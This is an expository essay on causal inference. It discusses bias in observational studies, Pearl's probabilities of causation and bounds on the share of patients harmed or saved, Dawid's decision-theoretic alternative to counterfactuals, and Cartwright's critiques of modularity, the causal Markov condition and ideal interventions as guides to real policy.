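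Measuring survival from the wrong date is an avoidable error. If researchers classify patients as treated from the day of diagnosis, although treatment began a year later, everyone in the treated group must have survived that year. The treatment then seems to prolong life even if it does nothing. A Swedish study modeled its analysis on a trial of when to begin dialysis and, by avoiding such errors, matched the trial's finding of little difference in deaths. Conventional analyses of the same question, which made these errors, reversed the association.

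In almost all of the 106 comparisons, researchers already knew the trial's result, and only 17 of the 49 studies had a public protocol, so some failures may never have been published. RCT-DUPLICATE did a harder test by making estimates for two trials that were still running. Both predictions agreed with the results, although one trial was too imprecise to test its prediction well.

Wang, Tang and colleagues describe an earlier review by Lars Hemkens and colleagues of 16 cases in which a study of routine health records was published before any trial. The studies tended to exaggerate the benefits, and their estimates for deaths differed from the trials' by a factor of 1.31 on average. The studies were not designed to copy a particular trial, so looser design may explain part of the gap. The researchers also had no known answer to aim for, which may explain another part, and the same is true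 of anyone who uses records because there is no trial.

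## Counterfactuals and whether decisions need them

Even a perfect randomised trial leaves some causal questions open. Suppose a trial finds that 50% of patients survive with a treatment and 50% survive without it. The treatment might have no effect on any patient's survival, or it might save half the patients and kill the other half. A larger trial couldn't distinguish these possibilities, because researchers can observe only one of each patient's two potential outcomes.

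The two populations differ at layer 3. Researchers can answer some questions at that layer by experiment, but Yang and Bareinboim point out that no randomised experiment can measure how many patients would live with a treatment and die without it.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Pearl defined three *probabilities of causation* for such questions. In the drug example, the *probability of necessity* is the chance that a patient who took the drug and survived would have died without it:

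P(Y<sub>X=0</sub> = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1).

All the treated survivors were resistant, and 30% of resistant patients die without the drug, so this probability is 0.30.

The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that a patient who went without the drug and died would have survived with it:

P(Y<sub>X=1</sub> = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0).

This is the 2.2% calculated earlier from the full model.

The *probability of necessity and sufficiency* is the share of all patients whom the drug would save:

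P(Y<sub>X=1</sub> = 1, Y<sub>X=0</sub> = 0).

It is 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075, because only resistant patients survive the drug and 30% of them need it. The share harmed, who would live without the drug and die with it, is 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.225. The full breakdown is:

| | Would live without the drug | Would die without the drug | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would live with the drug | 17.5% | 7.5% (saved) | 25% |
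| Would die with the drug | 22.5% (harmed) | 52.5% | 75% |
| Total | 40% | 60% | 100% |

### Bounds on the share saved

A trial reveals the totals in this table but not the four numbers inside it. The totals still limit what those numbers can be. Let p<sub>1</sub> be the survival rate with the drug and p<sub>0</sub> the rate without it. Everyone the drug saves would live with it, so the share saved can't exceed p<sub>1</sub>. They would also die without it, so the share can't exceed 1 − p<sub>0</sub>. Finally, p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>0</sub> equals the share saved minus the share harmed, because patients who would live either way count towards both rates. The share saved is therefore at least p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>0</sub>:

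max(0, p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>0</sub>) ≤ share saved ≤ min(p<sub>1</sub>, 1 − p<sub>0</sub>).

The same reasoning gives the limits on harm:

max(0, p<sub>0</sub> − p<sub>1</sub>) ≤ share harmed ≤ min(p<sub>0</sub>, 1 − p<sub>1</sub>).

If 25% of patients survive with the drug (p<sub>1</sub> = 0.25) and 40% survive without it (p<sub>0</sub> = 0.40), the drug saves between 0% and 25% of patients and kills between 15% and 40%. In the trial with 50% survival in both groups, each share could be anything from 0% to 50%. Both shares are 0% in one of the two populations and 50% in the other.

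Records of what happens when people choose their own treatment can narrow the range. Mueller and Pearl (2022) give an extreme example in *Personalized Decision Making*. Suppose a trial finds the same death rate with and without a drug, but everyone survives when free to choose whether to take it. The drug can't be useless, because letting people choose prevents deaths that occur when treatment is assigned at random.

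In the drug example, 44.2% of patients survive under the doctors' usual practice, against 40% if nobody takes the drug, so the drug must save at least 4.2% of patients. Anyone it harms must either have taken it and died or gone without it and lived, which describes 30.2% of patients in the records. Since the share harmed is 15 points higher than the share saved, the drug saves between 4.2% and 15.2% of patients and harms between 19.2% and 30.2%. Taking blood pressure into account narrows both ranges much further, because every patient with hypertension survives on the drug and almost nobody else does.

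| Evidence | Share saved | Share harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Trial alone | 0–25% | 15–40% |
| Trial and records of treatment and survival | 4.2–15.2% | 19.2–30.2% |
| Trial that also recorded blood pressure | 7.1–8.4% | 22.1–23.4% |
| True value | 7.5% | 22.5% |

### Dawid's objection

Wang and colleagues give an example of a true counterfactual that doesn't help with future choices. Someone offers you $10,000 for correctly predicting a coin toss, and you say heads and lose. If you had said tails, you would have won. But heads and tails were equally good guesses before the toss, and they will be equally good next time.

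*Causal Inference without Counterfactuals* (Dawid, 2000) argues that counterfactuals are unnecessary for predicting an action's likely effects and can be misleading. Nobody can observe counterfactuals or test the assumptions made about them, yet a study's conclusions may depend on those assumptions. Cartwright disputes the meaning that surgery gives to counterfactuals, while Dawid would rather do without them.

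Dawid developed an alternative to counterfactuals in later work, including *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2020). In his approach, someone choosing whether to take a drug compares the probabilities of each outcome if she takes it and if she doesn't, and picks the option with the better prospects. She needs two distributions of the outcome, one for each option, both at layer 2 of Pearl's hierarchy. She doesn't need the joint distribution of the two potential outcomes.

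Dawid and the statistician Stephen Senn applied this to medicine in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023). They recommend treating a patient whenever treatment raises the chance of recovery for people with the same known characteristics. No other rule based on the same information leads to more recoveries.

Dawid and Senn explain why guessing at a patient's potential outcomes would add nothing. Suppose a doctor doesn't know whether a patient has a gene that affects recovery. She could estimate the chance of recovery with and without the gene and average the two, weighted by how common the gene is, but this would only return the overall chance she started with. A patient's pair of potential outcomes is like a gene that nobody can ever test for. Dawid and Senn also doubt that such pairs exist, because a patient's response to each treatment would have to be settled before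 anyone chose one.

In *Probabilities of Causation* (2000), Jin Tian and Pearl describe a decision that does seem to need layer 3. Mr. B has survived a disease without taking a certain drug and is now considering taking it for pain relief. In a trial, 1.6% of patients on the drug died. But for people who, like Mr. B, survived without it, the risk could be as high as 3.1%.

Dawid's approach can handle this case. Mr. B's survival without the drug is an ordinary fact about him, and researchers could run a trial on people with the same history. If the drug would affect him now as it would have before, his question belongs to layer 2. Tian and Pearl's bound is still useful when nobody has run that trial.

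### Who or what caused a death

Dawid's claim in 2000 was about the effects of actions, but courts often ask what caused something that has already happened. A patient who dies after treatment would have died anyway if she belonged to the first of the two populations, but would have lived without treatment if she belonged to the second. A court that asks whether the treatment caused her death should therefore answer no in the first case and yes in the second, even though the trial results are the same. Dawid has also worked on this kind of question, with Monica Musio.

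In *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) suggest that layer 2 may be enough even here. On one reading of American malpractice law, a doctor is liable only if it was certain that the patient would die with the treatment and live without it. Layer 2 would establish that if the probability of death were 1 with the treatment and 0 without it. But this argument doesn't work for the civil courts' test of "more likely than not".

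Bounds are sometimes enough to decide a claim. Suppose a patient in the drug example took the drug and died. Given only the trial and the records of treatment and survival, the chance that she would have lived without it could be anything from 0% to 100%. But all the treated patients who died had normal blood pressure, and this fact narrows the range to 29.5%–31.2%. The family's claim would fail the test at any value in that range.

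### A drug for men and women

Mueller and Pearl argue that layer 3 matters for future treatment too. They imagine a trial of a drug for a deadly disease, in which 49% of patients survive with it and 21% without it. The figures are the same for men and women. A survey then finds that 70% of each sex choose to take the drug, with these results:

| | Survival among those who take it | Survival among those who avoid it |
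|---|---|---|
| Women | 27% | 70% |
| Men | 70% | 70% |

Any woman the drug would save either took it and lived or avoided it and died. Those two groups make up 28% of women, so the drug saves at most 28%. The trial shows that it saves at least 28%, so it saves exactly 28% and harms none. Among men, 70% survive when they choose for themselves, but only 21% would survive if none took the drug, so it must save at least 49%. The trial shows that it can't save more than 49%, so it saves exactly 49% of men and kills 21%. Mueller and Pearl conclude that a woman should take the drug without hesitation, whereas a man has cause for concern.

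Dawid and Senn consider what might follow if doctors weighed harm separately and treated men only when the drug saved more than three times as many as it killed. The drug saves 49% of men and kills 21%, which is below that ratio, so doctors would treat no men, and 21% would survive instead of 49%. Dawid and Senn find it hard to see how this could be ethical.

They also question whether anyone could combine a trial and a survey in this way, because the people in the trial would have to be like those in the survey. Even between two nearly identical parts of TARGET, an arthritis trial, the patients differed at the start, and so did the outcomes of those taking the same drug. Mueller and Pearl acknowledge that being in a trial may itself affect how patients respond.

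Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, accept the combined data but argue that the case for counterfactuals rests on an unfair comparison, because Mueller and Pearl used the survey for their counterfactual analysis but not for the layer 2 analysis. The survey shows which men would choose the drug, and combining it with the trial lets researchers calculate the drug's average effect in each group. The drug raises survival from 0% to 70% among men who would take it and lowers survival from 70% to 0% among those who would avoid it. A doctor who knows what a man would choose should therefore follow that choice, and 70% of men would then survive.

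Sarvet and Stensrud prove that this agreement is general. A trial and a survey together show that a treatment kills some patients if and only if they also show that it lowers average survival in at least one of two groups, the patients who would choose it and those who would not. In the original drug example, the drug raises survival from 60% to 74% among patients whom doctors would treat but lowers it from 32% to 5% among the rest.

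The theorem is about detecting harm, not measuring it. If half of the patients who chose the treatment survived, and half of those who avoided it did too, neither analysis would reveal any harm, even in the population where the treatment kills half the patients. The theorem also doesn't settle how much weight to give detected harm.

### Is it worse to kill a patient than to fail to save one?

The disagreement is about whether the value of an outcome can depend on what would have happened otherwise. Dawid, Senn, Sarvet and Stensrud judge how well a decision turned out by what happens to the patient. Mueller and Pearl also consider whether the treatment caused it. If a death counts the same whether a doctor caused it or failed to prevent it, the decision depends only on the share of patients saved minus the share harmed, which a trial can measure. If causing a death is worse, the decision may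 depend on each share separately.

Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues interpret the maxim "first, do no harm" as giving more weight to deaths from treatment than to deaths from withholding it. Sarvet and Stensrud reply that, in general, more people will die under such a policy. They add that medical ethics already allows doctors to use a new treatment that trials have shown to be as good as the old one, even though it may kill some people whom the old one would have saved. *The Application Matters* (2026), a blog post on medical ethics, argues that the maxim concerns the relationship between a patient and a doctor, which such weighting can't capture.

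Mueller and Pearl's argument about fear is less convincing. In another of their examples, a drug relieves pain, and the death rate is 10% with or without it. They say that everyone would consider the drug safe if it affected nobody's survival, but that many would fear it if it saved 10% of patients and killed another 10%. Yet in both cases, a patient who doesn't know which group she is in has a 10% chance of dying whether or not she takes the drug. The fear makes sense only if dying from the drug is worse than dying from the disease.

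People who do give harm extra weight need to know how common it is, and Dawid and Senn object that they usually can't. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, reply that an upper limit may be enough. They write the rule as

treat if share saved > (1 + λ) × share harmed,

where λ is the extra weight on harm. With λ = 0, this is Dawid and Senn's rule. With λ = 2, the treatment must save more than three times as many people as it harms. In one of Dawid and Senn's own examples, the treatment harms at most 12% of patients and saves 28 percentage points more than it harms. Even in the worst case it saves 40%, which is more than three times 12%, so the rule favours treatment although nobody knows the exact shares.

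With other records from the same trial population, the limit on harm is 16%. At that limit, the treatment would save 44%, which is less than three times 16%, so the decision remains open. Watson and Beckers show that further assuming the treatment doesn't lower anyone's chance of recovery settles the decision in favour of treatment, because it brings the limit on harm down to 11.5%. Data can refute this assumption but can't confirm it.

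Watson and Beckers also allow for outcomes that depend on pure chance, which partly answers Dawid's objection that potential outcomes require a deterministic world. Without further assumptions, allowing for chance doesn't change the bounds, but it makes the share harmed harder to interpret. Suppose every patient has a 50% chance of surviving, with or without treatment. Watson and Beckers' method treats the two outcomes as independent, so it counts 25% of patients as saved and 25% as harmed. This is a third population in which a trial would find 50% survival in both groups. It would be strange to refuse a treatment because of this kind of harm, and Watson and Beckers suggest taking this into account when choosing λ.

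The share saved may matter more to researchers deciding what to study next. Mueller and Pearl point out that if a drug saves some men and kills others, it is worth looking for a marker, such as a gene, that distinguishes them. A perfect marker would let doctors save everyone in the population where treatment saves half the patients and kills half, but no marker could raise survival above 50% in the population where treatment does nothing. Once researchers find a marker, though, they can run a trial in each group, and doctors need only those layer 2 results to decide whom to treat.

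## Modularity and the causal Markov condition

Calculations at layers 2 and 3 rely on surgery, which replaces one equation and keeps the rest. In the drug example, the official could change who got the drug without changing how the drug worked. *Modularity* is the assumption that someone could change each causal relation in a system without changing the others. Cartwright (2001) attributes to Pearl, Woodward, the philosopher Daniel Hausman and several economists the view that all causal systems are modular, and she argues that this view is mistaken.

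### Two senses of modularity

According to Cartwright, modularity rests on the idea that each effect in a system must be able to take any value in its range, whatever values the other effects take. She distinguishes two ways this could be true. In the first, another set of laws is possible that differs only in having a new law that fixes the value of one effect. Surgery represents this kind of change. In the second, each effect has its own cause, which directly affects nothing else in the system and can bring the effect to any value, whatever values its other causes take.

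The drug example is modular only in the first sense. We can replace any of its three equations and keep the other two. Treatment also has a suitable cause of its own, because the background factor U<sub>x</sub> can switch treatment on or off regardless of the patient's blood pressure. But survival has no such cause. U<sub>y</sub> affects only survival, and it makes no difference to patients who take the drug, since all the resistant ones live and all the others die.

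Cartwright accepts the idea of alternative laws because she thinks laws arise from stable arrangements of parts, so a different arrangement could produce different laws. But she sees no reason to think that the right alternative arrangement is always possible. Most of her paper is about the second sense, which she found people defending most explicitly.

### Systems that make testing easy

Cartwright calls a system *epistemically convenient* if its laws have the form

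x<sub>1</sub> ← u<sub>1</sub>

x<sub>2</sub> ← a<sub>21</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + u<sub>2</sub>

x<sub>n</sub> ← a<sub>n1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + … + a<sub>n,n−1</sub>x<sub>n−1</sub> + u<sub>n</sub>

and the u's vary independently of each other, with none of them always zero. Each u is then a cause that belongs to one effect.

Woodward's *Invariance, Modularity, and All That* borrows an example from Hausman in which salt water flows through pipes from chamber 1 to chambers 2 and 3, and from both into chamber 4. Suppose chambers 2 and 3 are each as salty as chamber 1, and the salinity of chamber 4 is the average of the salinities of chambers 2 and 3. An engineer can make this system convenient by giving each chamber its own extra supply of salt. To find out how chamber 2 affects chamber 4, she opens the supply to chamber 2 and leaves the others alone. For each extra gram per litre in chamber 2, chamber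 4 gains half a gram per litre. She is using the *method of concomitant variation*, which means varying one cause while holding the rest fixed.

Cartwright proved three theorems about such systems, assuming among other things that nothing causes itself and that quantities are related only if causal laws relate them. The first is that an equation fitting the records is causally correct if and only if it correctly predicts how the effect changes whenever any single u changes. Suppose someone notices that chambers 2 and 3 tend to get saltier together and concludes that chamber 2 makes chamber 3 salty. Opening the supply to chamber 2 has no effect on chamber 3, so an equation based on that conclusion predicts a change that doesn't happen.

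This test can be hard to use, because the researcher has to know how a change in one u affects every cause in the equation. The second theorem covers equations in which none of the causes affects another, so the predicted change is the change in u multiplied by a coefficient. The third theorem applies when a researcher has a hypothesis for every variable. If the hypotheses together predict all the changes correctly, they are all true.

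These theorems show why researchers would like convenient systems, but not how common such systems are. Woodward also points out that the proofs need a separate notion of a "genuine" cause. He doubts that any such notion is a better starting point than his own, which counts an equation as causally correct if it holds under interventions.

### Toasters, carburettors and bombs

Cartwright's main example of an inconvenient system is a toaster. Heat expands a sensor until it touches a trip plate and completes a circuit. An electromagnet then pulls a catch, which releases a lever. The lever moves the toast rack and breaks the circuit. A bolt fixes the rack to the lever, so as long as the toaster is intact, nothing can move the rack without moving the lever too.

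Hausman, defending modularity, suggests that the bolt might be the rack's own cause. He argues that the complete cause of an effect includes helping factors and the absence of disturbances, and that two effects won't share all of these. Cartwright replies that the bolt is part of the design that gives the toaster its causal laws, not one of the causes those laws describe. The bolt also doesn't vary in the right way. It is always in place in toasters that match the design. A few of the toasters a factory makes have loose bolts, but these may have other faults too, so the faults may not be independent. Disturbances often break the connection between cause and effect altogether, instead of changing the effect by a definite amount.

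The bolt matters for predicting the result of an action. If someone holds the rack still, the lever can't move either, and the circuit stays closed. Surgery on the rack's equation leaves the lever's equation unchanged, so it predicts that the lever will move and break the circuit. That would happen only if someone unbolted the rack first.

In *Hunting Causes and Using Them* (2007), Cartwright added the example of a carburettor, which mixes fuel and air for an engine. The shape of its chamber helps determine how much fuel comes from the pump and how much from a tube, along with several other relations. An engineer who reshapes the chamber to change one of these relations will also change others. Pearl had illustrated modularity with a circuit diagram in which each connection had its own mechanism. Cartwright answered that separate mechanisms would waste space and materials in a carburettor,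 where good design makes one part do several jobs.

Her third example is a bomb that nobody can defuse. It works only in a vacuum, and its makers have sealed it so that nobody can reach one part without disturbing them all. If all causation had to be modular, either such a device would be impossible or the events inside it would not cause one another. Yet those events would count as causes and effects by other standards, such as whether one transfers energy to the next. Cartwright also finds it odd that whether one thing causes another should depend on how the first came about.

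### Three motives for believing in modularity

Cartwright considers three reasons people might accept universal modularity anyway. The first, which the philosopher Arthur Fine suggested to her, is that they mistake a good test of causation for part of its meaning. She replies that there are equally good tests that don't need modularity.

Suppose the engineer can add salt only to chamber 1. Each extra gram per litre there raises the concentration in chambers 2 and 4 by a gram per litre, but half the rise in chamber 4 comes through chamber 3. If she knows this, perhaps from an earlier test with the pipe to chamber 2 closed, she can subtract that half and correctly find that chamber 2's effect is half a gram per litre. In general, this kind of experiment measures c + A, where c is the effect of interest and A is the effect through other routes. A is zero if the cause acts by only one route,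 but the experimenter must know A even then.

The placebo in a drug trial works in a similar way. Researchers usually let the effect of patients' hopes cancel out of the comparison instead of looking for a way to give the drug without changing those hopes. Woodward agrees with this description but says the researchers are still trying to find out what would happen if they could change only whether patients get the drug.

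He makes the same point about the neurobiologist Karl Lashley, who wanted to know whether the visual cortex helps blind rats run mazes. Lashley couldn't destroy it without damaging neighbouring areas, so he damaged different neighbouring areas in different groups of rats. All the groups did worse, which made it unlikely that the other damage explained the whole result. The experiment supports Cartwright's claim that researchers can manage without a separate way of changing each cause, but Woodward's account explains why Lashley took care to vary the other damage.

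The second motive, which Cartwright's doctoral students suggested, is that people need the concept of causation in order to act. Hausman makes this argument explicitly, saying that "human beings are actors, not just spectators". Cartwright replies that we can act on a cause that has several effects, provided we know their combined result. The engineer can use chamber 1 to make chamber 4 saltier even if she cannot change chamber 2 alone.

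The third motive is optimism. Modular systems are easier to study, which tempts people to assume that all systems are modular. Cartwright warns that those who do will use methods that can't produce the results they need.

### Woodward's weaker kind of possibility

Woodward defends something close to the first sense of modularity. He requires each equation to hold under some range of interventions on the causes in it. He also requires that it be possible to intervene on each effect in a way that disrupts only that effect's own equation. He argues that equations that fail the second requirement leave out some of the causal structure. If every way of moving a barometer needle changed how storms depend on air pressure, storms could change along with the needle while the pressure stayed the same. A causal diagram that showed pressure as the only link between needle and storm would then be wrong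 or incomplete.

Woodward uses "possible" in a weak sense, requiring only that it make sense to ask what the intervention would do and that the question have a definite answer. For example, we can use Newton's theory to work out how the tides would change if the moon were twice as far away and nothing else relevant changed, even if every real way of moving the moon would also affect the tides by some other route. The sealed bomb and the toaster are then not counterexamples. We may be able to work out from physics what would happen if one part inside the bomb failed, and we know what would happen if someone unbolted the toaster's rack and held it.

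Woodward admits that it is unclear how far this notion of possibility extends. His defence also makes modularity less useful, because an official who learns that a system is modular in this sense still doesn't know whether anyone can change one part of it alone.

Woodward and Cartwright also disagree about what causation is. For Woodward, the main question is whether changing one thing is a way of changing another. Cartwright thinks causation is a loose cluster of relations, and that the right test depends on what someone wants to use the answer for.

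### Pearl's falling objects

In *Hunting Causes with Cartwright*, Pearl (2007) argues that surgery doesn't require physical modularity. Surgery is an operation on symbols, and we can use it to define a quantity even if nobody can carry out the change. For example, no law or educational campaign can stop people smoking, but scientists can still define the effect of smoking on cancer and try to estimate it from feasible experiments.

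Pearl also argues that equations can share a parameter and still be modular. Two falling objects have accelerations

a<sub>1</sub> = g

a<sub>2</sub> = g

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Nobody can change g for one object and not the other. But someone can catch the first object, which replaces its equation with a<sub>1</sub> = 0 and leaves the second as it was. Gravity still acts on the first object, and the hand exerts an equal force in the opposite direction. In the same way, Pearl says, an engineer could control the flow of fuel in a carburettor by fitting a regulator to the tube, without touching the chamber. He wrote that he had yet to see an economic system that was not modular in this sense.

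This answers the argument from shared parameters, but it works because the hand acts on only one of the objects. Cartwright says some systems lack a cause of this kind. If a rod joined the two objects, catching one would stop both. The regulator would not help predict what happens when an engineer reshapes the chamber. She can still represent that change by altering several equations together, but only if she knows which equations it affects and how.

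Cartwright also reports that Pearl argued, in a seminar in 2000, that counterfactuals would be ambiguous without modularity. Suppose a factor A completely determines two others, B and C. If B had been different, would C have been different too? Surgery gives the answer no. Cartwright points out that we could equally well adopt a rule that gives the answer yes, because A would have had to be different. That rule is just as clear, although it would be a bad way to find out whether B causes C.

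The toaster and carburettor examples show that modularity can fail for ordinary actions on ordinary machines, so anyone who relies on it needs some knowledge of the particular system. The full title of Cartwright's 2001 paper says that modularity "can—and generally does—fail", but a handful of examples can't establish the general claim.

### The chemical plant

The rule that a blocked path carries no association depends on the causal Markov condition. Under this condition, once we know a variable's direct causes, the variable is independent of everything except its effects. *Should Causal Models always be Markovian?*, which proposes a model without the condition for some cases in medicine, traces the idea to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. In 1956, he described cases in which two correlated things become independent once we take their common cause into account, as the barometer needle and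 the storm do.

Cartwright's best-known counterexample is a chemical plant that uses a process with an element of pure chance. When the plant runs, it makes the chemical it is meant to make 80% of the time. Whenever it does, it also makes a pollutant. The plant is the only common cause, and neither product causes the other. If the condition held, the two products would be independent given that the plant was running, but they always occur together:

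| In 100 runs | Both products | Chemical only | Pollutant only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| What the condition implies | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 |

A researcher who trusted the condition would wrongly conclude that one product causes the other or that the two share another common cause.

Defenders of the condition reply that the example describes the cause too coarsely. If we knew whether the reaction had succeeded on a given run, we could learn nothing more about one product from the other. Cartwright can insist that nothing determines whether a run succeeds until the products appear. A structural causal model can't represent that directly, because all its randomness comes from its background variables. It has to treat the plant as if a hidden factor had determined the result of each run beforehand.

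For a plant, a finer description does seem likely. Entangled particles are a harder case. Measurements on a pair can be correlated even given the state that produced the pair, and standard quantum mechanics has no finer description that removes the correlation. In other cases, the link is not obviously causal. If a stone splits in two, the masses of the pieces must add up to the mass of the whole, so if we know the mass of the whole, we can work out the mass of one piece from the mass of the other.

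In practice, researchers can often treat the plant's products as having a hidden common cause by drawing a dashed arrow between them. The diagram then correctly implies that destroying the chemical after production won't remove the pollutant. But it gives the wrong answer if someone prevents the chemical by stopping the reaction, because that prevents the pollutant too. Stopping the reaction also violates modularity, since it changes two causal relations at once.

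### Deriving the Markov condition from manipulation

In *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, Hausman and Woodward (1999) tried to show that anyone who thinks we can use causes to manipulate their effects is committed to the Markov condition. They argue, roughly, that once we hold a variable's direct causes fixed, whatever still makes it vary acts like an intervention on it. An intervention on a variable affects only that variable and its effects, so the remaining variation should be independent of everything except that variable's effects.

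The chemical plant example shows which step Cartwright would reject. Once the plant is running, the amount of chemical varies only with whether the process succeeds. Success is not like an intervention on the chemical, because it also produces the pollutant.

After Cartwright criticised the argument in 2002, Hausman and Woodward acknowledged "gaps and difficulties", rebuilt it, and cast doubt on her examples in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* (2004). Later that year, in *Manipulation and the causal Markov condition*, they added that violations of the condition conflict with a widely shared expectation that correlations don't arise spontaneously. Most people probably do expect this, but the expectation may not hold for a partly random process.

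Cartwright (2006), in *From metaphysics to method*, made three objections to the derivation. She argued that its premise is that a relation is causal if it passes a particular kind of test, not that causes can be used to manipulate their effects; that the proof is invalid; and that the kind of test Hausman and Woodward want does not require the Markov condition.

*Comment on Hausman & Woodward on the causal Markov condition* (2006) also found the proof invalid. The argument was aimed at something substantially weaker than the condition and failed to establish even that. One problem was that its version of modularity dealt only with pairs of variables, and three variables can be dependent even if every pair is independent. For example, if we toss two coins, we can't tell from either result alone whether they match, but we can from both. Reformulating modularity would make the argument valid,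 but according to the comment, the result would probably not offer much new insight into why the condition holds.

In *Against modularity, the causal Markov condition and any link between the two* (2007), Cartwright also accepted Hausman and Woodward's claim that an equation is a causal law if it holds under suitably defined interventions on its causes. She considered this of "considerable practical import" because it gives researchers a way to test causal hypotheses. They disagreed about whether every system must allow such tests.

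### Effects that cancel out

Faithfulness, the other main assumption behind learning a causal diagram from data, fails when a cause affects something by two routes that cancel out, because the data then show an independence that the diagram doesn't imply. Woodward gives the equations

Y = aX + cZ

Z = bX

in which X has no overall effect on Y if a = −bc.

People often design such cancellation into machines. Suppose a boiler has an outdoor sensor. Each one-degree drop in the outdoor temperature cools the house by one degree if the boiler's output stays the same. But the sensor also raises the output by half a unit, and each unit warms the house by two degrees. The two effects cancel, so the outdoor and indoor temperatures are not associated in the records.

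Suppose the output also varies a little because people adjust the dial. The outdoor and indoor temperatures would be independent overall but associated on days with the same output. We would expect the same pattern if the output were a collider, like the sum of two dice. A discovery method that assumes faithfulness would therefore infer that the indoor temperature affects the boiler and that the boiler doesn't warm the house.

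Woodward deals with cancellation by distinguishing two kinds of cause. X is a *total cause* of Y if an intervention on X alone would change Y. It is a *contributing cause* if an intervention on X would change Y while other interventions held fixed the variables on the other routes from X to Y. The cold outside is a contributing cause of a cold house, but not a total cause. In these terms, the researcher has missed a contributing cause, and she needs an experiment or knowledge of the boiler to find it.

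### Which methods need these assumptions

Papineau regards faithfulness as one of two principles that researchers need to get from correlations to causes. The other is the Markov condition or, in his own version, a related principle that he names after Reichenbach. To predict the result of an action as well, they need modularity, at least for the relations the action might disturb. Other methods need less:

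| Method | Markov condition | Faithfulness | Modularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial of the action itself | No | No | No |
| Adjustment using a known causal diagram | Yes | No | Yes |
| Learning the diagram from independences, then predicting an action | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Trials need the fewest assumptions because the effect they measure includes the effects of whatever else the action changes. As Cartwright points out, randomisation balances the other causes of the outcome on average, whether or not the system is epistemically convenient. But a trial measures the effect of what the experimenters did, which may differ from the effect of the variable they had in mind. If a company fitted reshaped carburettors to half its cars at random, it would learn how the new shape affects fuel consumption, but not which of the altered causal relations was responsible.

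Someone who relies on a diagram has to consider whether the action would work like Pearl's hand, which stops one object and leaves the other falling, or like holding a toaster's rack, which also stops the lever. Records of the system's normal behavior may not show which case applies, because the rack follows the lever in both the intact toaster and the diagram.

Even a small experiment can expose a mistake in a diagram learned from data. If the owner of the house set the boiler to a constant output for a few weeks, the rooms would get colder whenever the weather did. If she then raised the output, they would get warmer, and she could reject the diagram in which the boiler doesn't heat the house.

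## Ideal interventions and real policies

The do-operator changes one variable and leaves everything else alone, except that variable's effects. Laws, taxes and hospital rules usually change several things at once. Cartwright therefore doubts that P(y | do(x)) gives policymakers the information they need. Her doubt extends to modular systems, where someone could in principle change one variable alone, because a real policy may still change others.

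### The axiom of composition

Cartwright, in *Counterfactuals in Economics*, criticises a rule that Pearl proved for structural causal models and called the *axiom of composition*. If a variable would have had a certain value anyway, forcing it to have that value changes nothing else. In the simplest case,

if W(u) = w, then Y<sub>w</sub>(u) = Y(u).

If the equation for W would have produced w anyway, replacing it with W = w doesn't change the inputs to the other equations, so their results stay the same.

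Suppose the health official in the drug example orders doctors to treat every patient with hypertension. The doctors already treat 90% of them, and according to the axiom the order makes no difference to those patients. But if she enforces the order by making nurses fill in a form for each patient, the nurses have less time for nursing, and patients who would have got the drug anyway may be worse off. Cartwright says realistic policies often violate the axiom like this. Governments often can't tell whether something will happen without a policy, so they adopt one to make sure, and the policy changes other variables, "some envisaged and some not".

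The example doesn't refute the axiom, because the axiom is about surgery on a causal model, not about orders. The official changed both who got the drug and how much time the nurses had. A model that included the nurses' time would represent both changes, and the axiom would hold in it. But the model would help her only if she thought of the nurses' time before issuing the order.

### Questions with several answers

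Cartwright distinguishes two kinds of "what if" question. An *implementation-specific* counterfactual states how the change would come about. An *implementation-neutral* one is about what would happen however the change came about, so it has an answer only if every way the change could come about leads to the same result.

She borrows an example from the economist Stephen LeRoy. Contraceptive pills can cause blood clots, but they also prevent pregnancy, which can cause clots too. How a woman's risk would change if she became pregnant therefore depends on why she became pregnant. If she had stopped taking the pill, she would lose the risk from the pill as she gained the risk from pregnancy, whereas if her sexual activity had changed, she would gain the second risk without losing the first.

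LeRoy's other example is a wheat market. Suppose that at a price of p dollars, farmers offer p tonnes and buyers want 20 − p tonnes. The price settles at $10, and buyers take 10 tonnes. A bad harvest that cuts what farmers offer by 2 tonnes at every price would raise the price to $11. So would a rise in incomes that made buyers want 2 tonnes more at every price, or a law setting a minimum price of $11.

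| Why the price rises to $11 | Tonnes farmers offer | Tonnes buyers take |
|---|---|---|
| Bad harvest | 9 | 9 |
| Higher incomes | 11 | 11 |
| Minimum price | 11 | 9 |

We can't predict how a price of $11 would affect sales without knowing why the price is $11. A real policy can sometimes resemble an ideal intervention. A minimum price comes closest, because it fixes the price without changing how farmers and buyers behave.

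The economist James Heckman defines the effect of price on demand as the change in demand when the price varies and the other causes of demand stay fixed. Researchers can measure this effect by comparing good and bad harvests, because the weather changes the price without directly changing what buyers want. But if everything that moved the price also affected buyers directly, nobody could vary the price alone. The effect would then be undefined, even if buyers cared about the price as much as before.

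Cartwright calls such quantities *impostor counterfactuals*. They look like answers to policy questions, but in her view they mainly measure how much one factor contributes to another, and only in systems where that factor can vary alone. Those contributions still matter on her account, because predicting the results of a real policy requires a causal model, and a causal model consists of hypotheses about such contributions.

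### Smoking, advertising and cancer

Pearl replied to Cartwright in 2007 and 2010, and restated his position in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (2018). He argues that do-calculus can evaluate policies that change several things at once, as long as the model describes those changes and they "are not left to guesswork". If nobody knows what the nurses' form will affect, no method can predict its results. Cartwright agrees that predicting a policy's results requires a model of everything relevant that it changes. She adds that a model of how someone will carry out a policy is often more improvised than the model of the system, and takes far more local knowledge.

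Pearl also argues that the effects of ideal interventions are useful to know. The effect of smoking on cancer is worth estimating even if no government can directly stop people smoking. It depends on biology, so it should be more stable than the effect of cigarette advertising, which depends on culture. A single estimate can also inform decisions about advertising, taxes and school programmes. If smoking had no effect on cancer, Pearl says, none of these would reduce cancer.

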